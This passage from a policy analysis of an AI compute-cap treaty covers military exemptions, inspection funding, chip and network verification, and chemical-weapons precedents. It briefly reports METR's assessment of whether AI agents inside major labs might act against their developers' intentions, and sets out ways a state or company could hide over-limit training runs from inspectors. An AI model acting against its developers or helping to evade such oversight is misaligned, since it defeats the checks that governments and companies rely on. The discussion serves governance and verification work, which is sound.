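| The IAEA reports on selected facilities | The agency reports on the country as a whole |
| A fixed budget restricts the number of visits | Owners pay a fee for each chip |

The last two changes depend on knowing how many chips a country should have, which inspectors would need to work out from the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and the other suppliers. If the records showed 12 million H100-equivalents and the listed sites held 11.4 million, the government would have to account for the other 600,000. Some would have failed and others would be in transit, but a gap that size could also hide a very large training run. The number is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China is slightly higher.

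Money should be much less of a problem than it has been for the IAEA. If 12 million H100-equivalents sat in data centres of 100,000 each, there would be 120 sites to inspect. Brookhaven's estimate works out at 40 person-days a year for each nuclear location. At that rate, the 120 data centres would take 4,800 person-days a year, little more than half of what the IAEA was already doing in 1996. The real total would be higher, because many sites are smaller and inspectors would also have to look for hidden ones. But even a very expensive inspectorate would cost little by the industry's standards. Hibbs estimated that verifying a ban on bomb material would cost perhaps $300 million a year. Spread over 12 million H100-equivalents, that is $25 a year each, for a chip that cost $34,000 at launch.

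A fee would also protect the inspectors' independence. The IAEA has come to rely on voluntary contributions from a few rich states, led by the United States, and Hibbs reports that some members of its board think this threatens the agency's impartiality. If the treaty set the fee, neither the United States nor China could cut the inspectorate's funding by withholding a donation.

The hardest change to win would be ending the right to remove a site from the inspection list. Washington insisted on that right in the nuclear agreement because it might need any plant for its weapons programme. Under a compute cap with no exemptions, it would have no lawful use for an unlisted data centre above the threshold, so a demand to keep the right would be a warning sign that it might break the cap.

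Before they sign, other governments should also settle which countries will be inspected first. Founding members of the NPT without nuclear weapons had about two years to bring their inspection agreements into force, while the American agreement took more than ten. A compute treaty could let other countries refuse inspectors until the first count in the United States and China is finished.

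## Whether government and military computing would be exempt

The American and Chinese armed forces and intelligence agencies will almost certainly ask for an exemption from any compute cap. They don't want a rival's inspectors to learn what they are working on, and each side suspects that the other would keep training AI models in secret. They can also point out that recent AI laws already exempt them.

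Even if every party got the same exemption, it would most benefit states that have both large government computers and companies that can quickly supply more.

### What one exempt cluster could do

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and one party has an exempt military cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a real run gets 40 per cent of that, then:

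- 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster would pass the cap in a working day, and in a month it could train a model with a hundred times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that passing the cap would take under three hours on their faster assumptions. Exempting less than 1 per cent of American AI compute would allow a cluster of this size.

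An exempt cluster that needed a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP could have only about 80 chips, or 32 if the chips are assumed to run faster. No defence ministry would bargain hard to exempt a cluster that small.

The benefits of a military exemption would also spread beyond the army. Staff could copy the trained model to a civilian data centre, or the company that trained it could have it write millions of worked answers and use them to train a smaller civilian model within the cap. American and Chinese firms would then profit from exempt training runs that few other countries' armies could afford.

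### Government machines and government contracts

Epoch AI found in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the capacity in known AI supercomputers, up from 40 per cent in 2019. But governments also own or pay for some very large machines. The sizes below are approximate, and the times assume 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Machine | Operator | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
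| Solstice (announced in 2025) | Argonne National Laboratory, United States | 240,000 | 3 hours |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, United States | 44,000 | 16 hours |
| JUPITER | Jülich research centre, Germany | 24,000 | 29 hours |
| Hohhot computing centre | China Mobile, a state-owned company | 6,800 | 4 days |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, United Kingdom | 5,400 | 5 days |

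El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons, so Washington could readily argue for exempting it. The others are mainly civilian. European governments would also gain something from an exemption, but Brazil and Indonesia have no public machine of this size. China publishes very little about its army's computers, so the table probably understates what its government has.

A government that wanted more computing power could buy it from a company. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government agencies, including for secret and top-secret work, and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At around 1,000 watts a chip and allowing for cooling, that could power roughly a million H100s, although Amazon will use part of it for ordinary computing.

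Washington could also turn an existing data centre into a military one by contract. The Pentagon would lease the building, classify the work and hire the company's engineers to train a model there. The same people would use the same chips as before, but the inspectors would have to stay outside.

The business relationships for this already exist. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an essay discussing OpenAI's later deal with the Pentagon, warns that classified settings could make the abuse of AI much harder to detect. The essay focuses mainly on surveillance of citizens, but a classified training run would be just as hard for outsiders to notice.

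### What the armies use now

So far, both armies appear mainly to use models that companies trained. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the three American nuclear-weapons laboratories. That December the Pentagon put Google's Gemini on a platform open to about three million military and civilian staff.

In 2024, researchers at China's Academy of Military Science described adapting Llama, an openly released model from the American company Meta, to analyse military intelligence. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology. An American official said in June 2025 that Chinese military procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military operations also assumes that both armies will keep using AI.

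Neither army has publicly acknowledged training a frontier model of its own. Adapting an existing model takes far less compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each fragment of text it processes, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per fragment. If an army trained it further on ten billion fragments of classified text, or some seven billion words, the run would take:

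6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is below even the 10²² at which MIRI's draft would require a report. A cap would therefore restrict armies' current uses of AI less than they may claim, but they would lose the chance to train much stronger models later.

### Exemptions already in law

Four existing texts show what an exemption might look like.

| Text | Operative words | Who decides | Known use |
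|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Developers and governments, subject to the courts | Automatic, so there is no count |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" | Each party | Automatic, so there is no count |
| IAEA model safeguards agreement, 1972 | "non-proscribed military activity" | The state, after making an arrangement with the IAEA | None for naval fuel by 2025 |
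| US law on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1998 | "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" | The President | No known refusal |

The EU's exclusion depends on a system's purpose. Because of the word "exclusively", a system sold to both hospitals and armies stays under the Act. But the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor building something only for military use is exempt just as a defence ministry is. A compute treaty that copied this wording would permit the kind of leased data centre described above.

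The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights goes further. Besides excluding defence, it doesn't require a party to cover activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still respect international law. Each government would initially decide which activities qualify.

Neither text limits the size of training runs, so these exclusions do not defeat the main purpose of either. A compute cap meant to prevent a catastrophe is more like arms control, where treaties bind armies first. The bans on chemical and biological weapons would be nearly useless if they exempted military programmes.

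#### Fuel for submarines

The NPT bars non-nuclear states from making bombs but not from powering submarines with reactors. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for such a use. It must promise not to make weapons from the material, keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition, and accept safeguards again when the material returns to peaceful use. The arrangement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so inspectors cannot follow the fuel into the submarine.

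This gap is large, because the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and an American submarine reactor contains hundreds of kilograms. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan. Australia is to get submarines from the United States and Britain, Brazil is building its own, and both have been negotiating arrangements with the IAEA. China has objected to the Australian plan as a proliferation risk.

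The exemption for nuclear-powered submarines is open to every state without nuclear weapons, but only a state that can build the submarines, or has an ally willing to supply them, can use it. A military exemption from a compute cap would have the same problem.

A military exemption for computing would also be harder to police than one for submarine fuel. When uranium comes back from a submarine, inspectors can measure it and look for a shortfall. If an army borrowed 100,000 chips for a month and returned them all, inspectors would find none missing, even if the army had used them to train a forbidden model and stored it elsewhere.

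#### The President's power to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspected state can protect its secrets during the visit but may not turn the inspectors away. Congress nevertheless passed a law that lets the President refuse any inspection on national-security grounds. As with the exclusion in the US Additional Protocol, the government under inspection makes the decision. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States.

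No party had requested a challenge inspection anywhere by 2025, so no President had needed to refuse one. The power to refuse may still have discouraged requests, since a government has less reason to request an inspection that it expects the United States to block. It is also a warning for anyone negotiating a compute cap, because Congress wrote an exception into American law a year after the convention came into force, even though the convention permits no reservations to its articles.

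### What the draft treaties allow

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no military exemption. Each government must report runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", which covers the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army. The ban on larger runs also applies to governments. None of the draft's named exceptions is for weapons.

Read literally, these rules would let a Chinese inspector stop the Pentagon from training a model with 10²³ FLOP. The proposal anticipates that some training data will be classified, so it would have inspectors view that data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what.

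Other articles make some concessions on this point. Verification may vary with a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", and foreign inspectors might get less physical access to a sensitive site. In their commentary, the authors explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the 16-chip threshold for monitoring without doing any AI work. The authors would still require proof that nobody uses these data centres for dangerous AI, but they concede that using different methods for different sites could damage the agreement if governments thought the differences unfair.

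The draft has a good safeguard against abuse of this clause, which requires owners to switch off any chips about which the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance. But the United States could use its veto over the technical body to block such an order against a Pentagon cluster, while Brazil could not protect its army's cluster in the same way. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

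The United States and China could also agree to exempt each other. The list of exceptions ends with "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the technical body and answers to Washington and Beijing. If both governments wanted larger military models, they could press for an exception for "defensive" training, and no other party would have a vote.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes such a bargain much harder. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. A majority can order a challenge inspection, and two-thirds must approve any exception to the training limits. However, the inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team, so it could delay an inspection by rejecting proposed inspectors.

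Plan A's transparency rules set different levels of privacy for different uses of AI, but they have no separate category for armed forces or intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether a classified military data centre would fall under the ordinary rules or outside the plan.

Under the ordinary rules, the army would have little privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps would let governments read nearly all use of AI models. It says that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run fully unlogged requests, and that Plan A reserves this capacity for consumers. An army planning an operation would also want its requests kept secret, especially from any auditor working for its rival.

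### No exemption

The best argument against any exemption is that, if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built by an army is as dangerous as one built by a company and would not protect that army. A ban without exceptions is also easier to enforce. Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would not need to establish its purpose, and a soldier who knew of a secret run would know it was illegal. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers especially useful because rival states may be unable to spy inside military facilities.

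A general would reply that the other side will cheat. This is a serious worry, but an exemption makes it worse, because a rival could then do the same training runs legally as well as secretly. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* argues that Americans need not give up privacy for protection, pointing to the country's two oceans, its thousands of nuclear weapons and a military budget larger than China's and Russia's combined. The same advantages put the United States in a good position to take the risk of a rival cheating and do without secret training runs.

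This option does not revive the discrimination charge, as long as the strongest states cannot block inspections of themselves. Its political weakness is that either army might persuade its government not to sign.

### An exemption for use but not training

Armies could instead run existing models in closed data centres while the cap on training stayed the same for everyone. They could then keep doing most of what they are known to do with AI now, so they would have less reason to oppose the treaty.

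Chips that run a model can usually train one too, so if inspectors cannot enter the building, an exemption for running models would in effect cover training as well. Training normally needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Negotiators could therefore reduce the danger by requiring slow connections, though someone would still have to check the cables.

Secret use of AI models could itself become dangerous. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models probably could not do much to help create superintelligence, but AI systems have since taken on more of the research needed to build their successors. A closed military data centre could use such systems to develop better training methods, which the draft's limits on research are meant to prevent.

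The charge of discrimination would partly apply again. Every army would have the same right to run models in secret, but the American and Chinese armies would have far more chips to run them on. This would be less serious than an exemption for training, because it would preserve the two armies' existing advantage without letting them train stronger models.

### A counted military allowance

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each party to keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack. The limit is the same for the United States and Malta, and the parties must declare what they make. A compute treaty could similarly let each party's armed forces do one declared run a year of up to, say, 10²⁵ FLOP.

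A modest military allowance is attractive because an army with a legal programme may be less tempted to start an illegal one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of the permitted size in 29 days. Those chips cost $340 million at the launch price, so a middle-sized country could afford to use its allowance.

Yet a tonne of nerve agent is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of tonnes that Russia and the United States once had, whereas a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times the limit and needs to succeed only once. If all 191 members of the NPT joined the compute treaty and used their allowances, there could be 191 such runs every year, so an equal allowance would be fair but would multiply the danger. The suppliers would probably want to restrict the allowance to a few trusted states, and the treaty would then have two classes of members, like the NPT. If they set it in proportion to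 existing military computing, they would repeat the battleship ratio that Japan resented. Either arrangement would fully revive the charge of discrimination.

### Inspection that shields secrets

A state can sometimes prove that it is keeping to a limit without revealing much else. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases, which must be at least as secret as nearly all data centres. They counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections of all kinds under the treaty.

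To verify a compute cap, inspectors would need to know how many chips a military site has, how fast the connections between them are, and whether many of them have worked on the same task for a long time. They would not need to know which target an analyst asked about. The treaty could let the army screen off other equipment and choose cleared inspectors from an agreed list.

The rules for chemical inspections would need changing for data centres, though. They let a state protect its secrets by "logging off of computer systems", which barely hinders a search for nerve gas but could hide the activity that inspectors had come to a data centre to check.

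Of the four options, this is the easiest to combine with a cap that has no exemptions, and together they would let armies keep their work secret without letting them train larger models. Whether other governments consider it fair would depend on who decides that a site is sensitive. If Washington could put any leased data centre in that category, private companies would soon seek military contracts to get the same secrecy. A treaty could prevent this by giving every party the same maximum number of chips at shielded sites, and by keeping MIRI's rule that chips must be switched off when inspectors cannot get enough assurance. The inspected state should have no vote on that finding, whether the chips belong to the Pentagon or to the Brazilian army.

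## Whether caps can be verified in privately owned data centres

Companies own most of the chips that a compute cap would limit. They rent many of these chips to other companies, which use them to train models or to run models for their own customers. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone in that chain had broken the limit, without learning everyone else's secrets.

### What an inspector has to find out

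To conclude that a country has kept to a cap, inspectors need to know where its chips are and that none has gone missing. In each data centre, they also need to know whether the chips are training models or running them, and how many FLOP each training run has used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a rational cheat will look for the weakest check, so that check largely determines how good the whole system is.

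Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a process in which governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, register them and install cameras to check that none are removed. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because the most advanced come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

Inspectors can detect a large theft by checking a small sample of the chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a building were missing, a check of 300 random places in the racks would find a gap about 95 per cent of the time. Small thefts are much harder to detect. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need to check about 17,000 places to have the same chance of noticing 16 missing chips, and cameras on the doors would cost less than that.

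Inspectors can look at how much data moves between chips to tell training a model from running one. In ordinary training, chips keep exchanging updates to all the numbers in the model. If a model has a trillion numbers and each takes one byte, an update is 10¹² bytes, and a link that carries 10 megabytes a second would need more than a day to send it. The same link could easily carry the text of a model's answers to thousands of users. Inspectors could therefore put slow links around groups of, say, 128 chips, and the owner could still serve customers without showing anyone its code.

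Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support this idea, and a separate team at Amodo has built a prototype. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Developers also do much of their later training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and most of that work looks like running the model.

The size of a training run is the hardest thing to establish. A company could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could check that the jobs add up to all the time the chips were working. In a building with 100,000 H100s, a 30-day month has 72 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, just under 1 per cent of the month's total. If the inspectors' measurements were accurate only to within 1 per cent, the company could hide a forbidden run of that size every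 month.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 96 per cent of the month, so nobody could hide it in a measurement error. A low cap makes the suppliers' sacrifice more convincing but is much harder to check in their largest buildings, which complicates the case for equal caps.

Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which are larger than the ones MIRI wants to prevent. In two months, 4,000 H100s could do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is eight times MIRI's limit.

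### Landlords and tenants

The companies that train the best-known American models mostly use data centres owned by other companies. Galileo Research (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's data, reports that OpenAI owned no operating data centre and Anthropic owned none of its physical infrastructure. It puts OpenAI's capacity at 15.3 gigawatts. That figure probably includes buildings still on order, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that all American AI data centres together will need only 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

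Microsoft owned about 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity but used only 2 for its own AI and rented out the rest. xAI had 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power over a million H100s, and had leased its first big site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Meta is building Hyperion, a site planned at 2 to 5 gigawatts, which would make Meta the largest company that owns its data centres and uses them itself.

In China, the large owners include state-controlled telecoms companies and private ones such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reliable figures for single sites are scarce. China Mobile's centre in Hohhot has about 6,800 H100-equivalents. China has roughly 2 million in total, enough to fill nearly 300 sites of that size, so some sites are probably much bigger.

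An inspector in Texas might therefore have to deal with a landlord that knows how much electricity the chips use, a tenant that knows what they are computing, and the tenant's customers. If the tenant broke the cap, the landlord could say it didn't know. Baker and colleagues suggest making the landlord, or its government, responsible for reporting violations. A landlord that failed to report a violation it should have noticed would then share the blame.

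### Six ways of checking

The RAND paper sorts the possible checks into six groups. Each could in principle verify an agreement on its own if fully developed, and several together would be harder to fool.

| Approach | What it can detect | Readiness | Whom inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | On sale, but probably not secure against a government | The chip's designer and maker |
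| Taps on network cables | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Needs development and pilots | Makers of the taps and of the computers that analyse the data |
| Sensors for power and heat | Work missing from the records | Simple sensors exist, reliable analysis doesn't | Makers of the sensors and of the computers that repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about | Could start soon | Employees, who must trust the protection offered |
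| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Could start soon | Their own ability to spot a lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret orders, stolen records | In use | Their own spies, or another country's |

#### Features built into chips

Some chips can already block unapproved software at startup and sign a certificate recording which program they ran. A feature called confidential computing lets a company and an inspector run an agreed test on a model without the inspector seeing the model or the company seeing the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

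These features give the most detailed information of the six approaches, but governments would probably find ways around them. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. By Intel's count, people found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

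China would also have to trust certificates from chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and the United States would have to trust certificates from Huawei's chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that secure enough features were at least two years away.

#### Devices attached to chips

A network tap copies some of the data that passes along a cable, so inspectors could use one to catch a company that declares its chips are answering customers' questions when they are training a large model. Engineers could fit taps to existing data centres, but the fastest connections are often packaged with the chips, and tapping those would mean redesigning the hardware. Encryption can also make the copied data useless unless the company shares the key.

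Sensors that measure electricity or heat are simpler and give less detail. Inspectors would combine them with a test that repeats part of the declared work. The company saves copies of its model as training proceeds, and inspectors rerun random stretches of the training on computers they trust to see whether they get the same result. If a company falsified 3,000 stretches and inspectors reran one in every thousand, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch.

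The test works only if rerunning a falsified stretch exposes it, and researchers haven't yet found a reliable way to stop a company from designing code or data to pass the test. Both governments would also need to trust the computers that do the checking.

#### People

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A violation would be hard to keep secret among so many people. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With only 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Colleagues' decisions are not independent, but the example shows why a cheat would keep the team small. As AI systems take over more of the work, small teams will also be able to do more.

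Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin long before engineers finish the new devices. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence staff. A Chinese engineer would still take an enormous risk by reporting a secret state project to Americans.

Spying doesn't require anyone's permission, but few countries have good intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States. That would do little to help a country such as Brazil if the two had agreed to cheat together, or if one kept quiet about what it knew in exchange for a favour.

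### How soon inspectors could rely on them

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The report deliberately makes the problem difficult by assuming that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms would arrive quickly, and that agreements would have to cover secret military uses.

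Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods they review need years of research. The difference is mainly in how much access inspectors are given. Inspectors who may walk around the building, question staff and look at code can do without much of the missing technology. The Oxford report looks for methods that would work between rivals who refuse that much access.

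AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that fairly simple inspections would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. It compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for a run that fills a large data centre for months, but less convincing for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s can finish in seven hours.

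*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists what governments can verify now or could soon, including the amount of compute, its location, and how much of it goes to training. An inspector with those three facts could enforce a ban on all training, or a very high cap, better than a low cap, because enforcing a low cap also requires information about individual runs.

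#### The 99 per cent

Plan A depends on most chips being in places that inspectors can find. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimated that the monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

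One per cent of a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents would still be 171,000. If those could work together at the usual 40 per cent utilisation, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours. They probably couldn't work together that efficiently, because small clusters in many places are slow to exchange data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

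However, even that is a serious amount if the cap is low. If frontier scale means the largest runs of 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then 0.1 per cent of that is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half of MIRI's limit for training and five times its limit for post-training.

Declaring chips also poses a political problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, nearly 4 per cent of the world total. Many may be in large buildings where inspectors could easily count them, but their owners would have to admit to having them. Washington might need to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date. *Additional Research for Plan A* describes the plan's modelling of secret projects as a "current best guess".

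### Trade secrets and customers

A company that lets foreign inspectors into its data centre could expose its finished models, training methods and customers' data. The most developed proposals try to prevent all three from leaving the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The taps would turn the traffic into hashes, which are short strings computed from data. In practice nobody can work out the data from a good hash, or find other data that gives the same one. The company would keep the data and give the inspector only the hashes. The inspector could later pick some hashes at random and demand the matching records, and the company couldn't substitute false ones.

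The records must still be checked somewhere. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes putting them into a sealed set of computers at the site that releases only an answer in an agreed form. The Oxford report proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. In either case, Chinese inspectors could learn that an American company had trained within the limit without learning how it did the training.

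Inspections could also expose the data of customers who never agreed to them. A hospital or law firm may send confidential documents to a model that runs in the same building as a training project. Inspectors need training records to enforce a compute cap, but they can leave customers' text alone if slow links or some other check shows that the chips handling it aren't training. Cankaya doubts that FLOP totals would be enough to catch secret work, and wants evidence of everything the chips do. That evidence would support stricter rules, such as bans on particular uses of AI, but it would put everyone's conversations among the records open to random checks.

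Secure network taps may be affordable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya aims for a cost of less than 10 per cent of that of the hardware being monitored, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are mostly targets, since the paper calls for demonstrations and pilots, starting with chips that only run models.

False alarms could do more damage than the cost. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would have to explain several false alarms every day, and a cheat could pass off a real violation as another one. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that somebody still has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or part of a secret project. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then running a focused investigation and, if necessary,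 temporarily pausing the cluster. Governments would benefit from agreeing on that procedure before the first alarm.

### Warrants and borders

In the United States, a company can usually insist on a warrant before officials inspect its premises. The Supreme Court confirmed this for workplace-safety inspections in Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc. (1978), but it also let judges issue such warrants based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the company had done anything wrong. In a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and selling firearms, inspectors don't need a warrant.

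Congress took a similar approach in its 1998 law on the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an owner refuses an inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to suspect a violation, for a challenge inspection. If a hearing over a data centre took two days, a 100,000-chip cluster could complete six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP and delete the files in that time.

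Congress could reduce the delay by requiring owners to consent to inspections when they register a large cluster. Taps and cameras already in place would also keep recording during a legal dispute.

In China, a court is unlikely to stop an inspection that the government wants, but an American inspector would worry that the company and the government were hiding something together. Even with equal inspection rights on paper, Chinese inspectors could face a slow but visible legal process in Texas, while American inspectors could get in quickly but see only what the Chinese government was willing to show them.

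Many of the companies also operate across borders. Suppose one company trained parts of a model in Texas, Ireland and Malaysia, using 9 × 10²³ FLOP in each place. Each government could truthfully report a run below the limit, even though training the whole model took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would need to compare the records for each model across countries.

National laws could obstruct inspections. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, and European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data. Governments would have to change or override such rules for an inspectorate. They would also have to decide which country is responsible for a Chinese company that rents American-owned chips in Malaysia. The simplest choice is the country where the chips are, because its government can switch off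 the power.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

Foreign inspectors already visit private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A plant that makes pesticides or plastics may use chemicals that could also go into nerve gas or mustard gas, so companies report what they produce and inspectors check some of the reports. Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could visit nearly 5,000 industrial sites and made about 241 inspections a year.

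Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before they visit a plant that handles the more worrying industrial chemicals, and may stay for up to four days. At ordinary plants they give five days' notice and stay for one day.

The chemical industry worried about its secrets as much as AI companies do now. In the late 1980s, before diplomats had finished the convention, several countries held trial inspections to find out what inspectors needed to see. The main American trade association eventually supported the convention. The equipment that analyses samples can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so inspectors don't learn what else the sample contains. The sealed computers in Cankaya's design would do much the same for AI.

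American law also lets companies seek compensation from their own government for certain losses caused by inspectors, including losses from the disclosure of business secrets. An AI company with a model worth billions would want a similar guarantee, and a government that offered one would have a strong reason to supervise the inspectors carefully.

The precedent of the Chemical Weapons Convention is less encouraging on speed and fairness. The United States joined in 1997 but opened its industrial plants to inspectors only in 2000, because it was slow to pass the necessary law and regulations. Meanwhile, inspectors were already visiting companies in other countries. If the same thing happened under a compute cap, Brazilian laboratories could be inspected for three years before American rules allowed inspectors into Microsoft's data centres.

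The convention also limits inspections of ordinary plants. A country can receive at most 20 a year, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that is lower. A country with 20 such plants can therefore get up to four inspections, enough to cover a fifth of them, while a country with 1,000 can get up to 20, enough to cover 2 per cent. This protects countries with big industries, which under a compute cap would be the suppliers. If the United States had 120 large data centres, the formula would allow at most nine inspections a year.

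Occasional visits would be much less useful in a data centre than in a chemical plant, where production of a banned chemical can leave traces in pipes and drains for a long time. A company can delete everything a training run leaves in the building, and five days' notice is ample time to do so. Negotiators could borrow the chemical convention's rules on secrecy, warrants and compensation, but they would also need equipment that keeps recording between visits.

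### Assessors by invitation

American AI companies have begun to admit outsiders without any treaty. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* says these tests focused on particular abilities, such as planning laboratory work or hacking.

The nonprofit METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader assessment, which examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They could keep information out of the public report, but METR stated that, except where noted, nothing they withheld was important to its conclusions.

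An assessor with that kind of access may learn things about a model that a treaty inspector would not learn from a chip register. The exercise also weakens companies' argument that no outsider can examine their internal models without endangering their secrets.

But the four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them can decline next time. Other companies don't have to take part at all. An assessor who is refused a file can complain in public, whereas a treaty inspector could report the refusal to other governments as a breach.

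METR was also assessing whether AI agents were dangerous. It did not measure the country's total compute, and companies that rent out data centres, such as Microsoft, did not take part. METR is an American organisation, and China would have to trust its findings. This is closer to the nuclear powers' voluntary offers to accept inspections, under which the state chose the sites, than to an inspection that another country can demand.

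Under a treaty, METR's staff could help train the first international inspectors, and the companies could show the inspectors which records are worth requesting. The inspectors' right to enter data centres would have to come from the treaty and national law, so that a company could not withdraw it during a dispute.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

Even perfect inspectors would be enforcing a limit that gets weaker every year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a cluster of 16 H100s will be able to do after one year what takes 48 now. To give the same assurance as on the day of signing, the threshold has to fall at the same rate:

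16 ÷ 3ᵗ = 1, so t = ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

| Years after signing | Training limit that gives the same assurance | Cluster threshold, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
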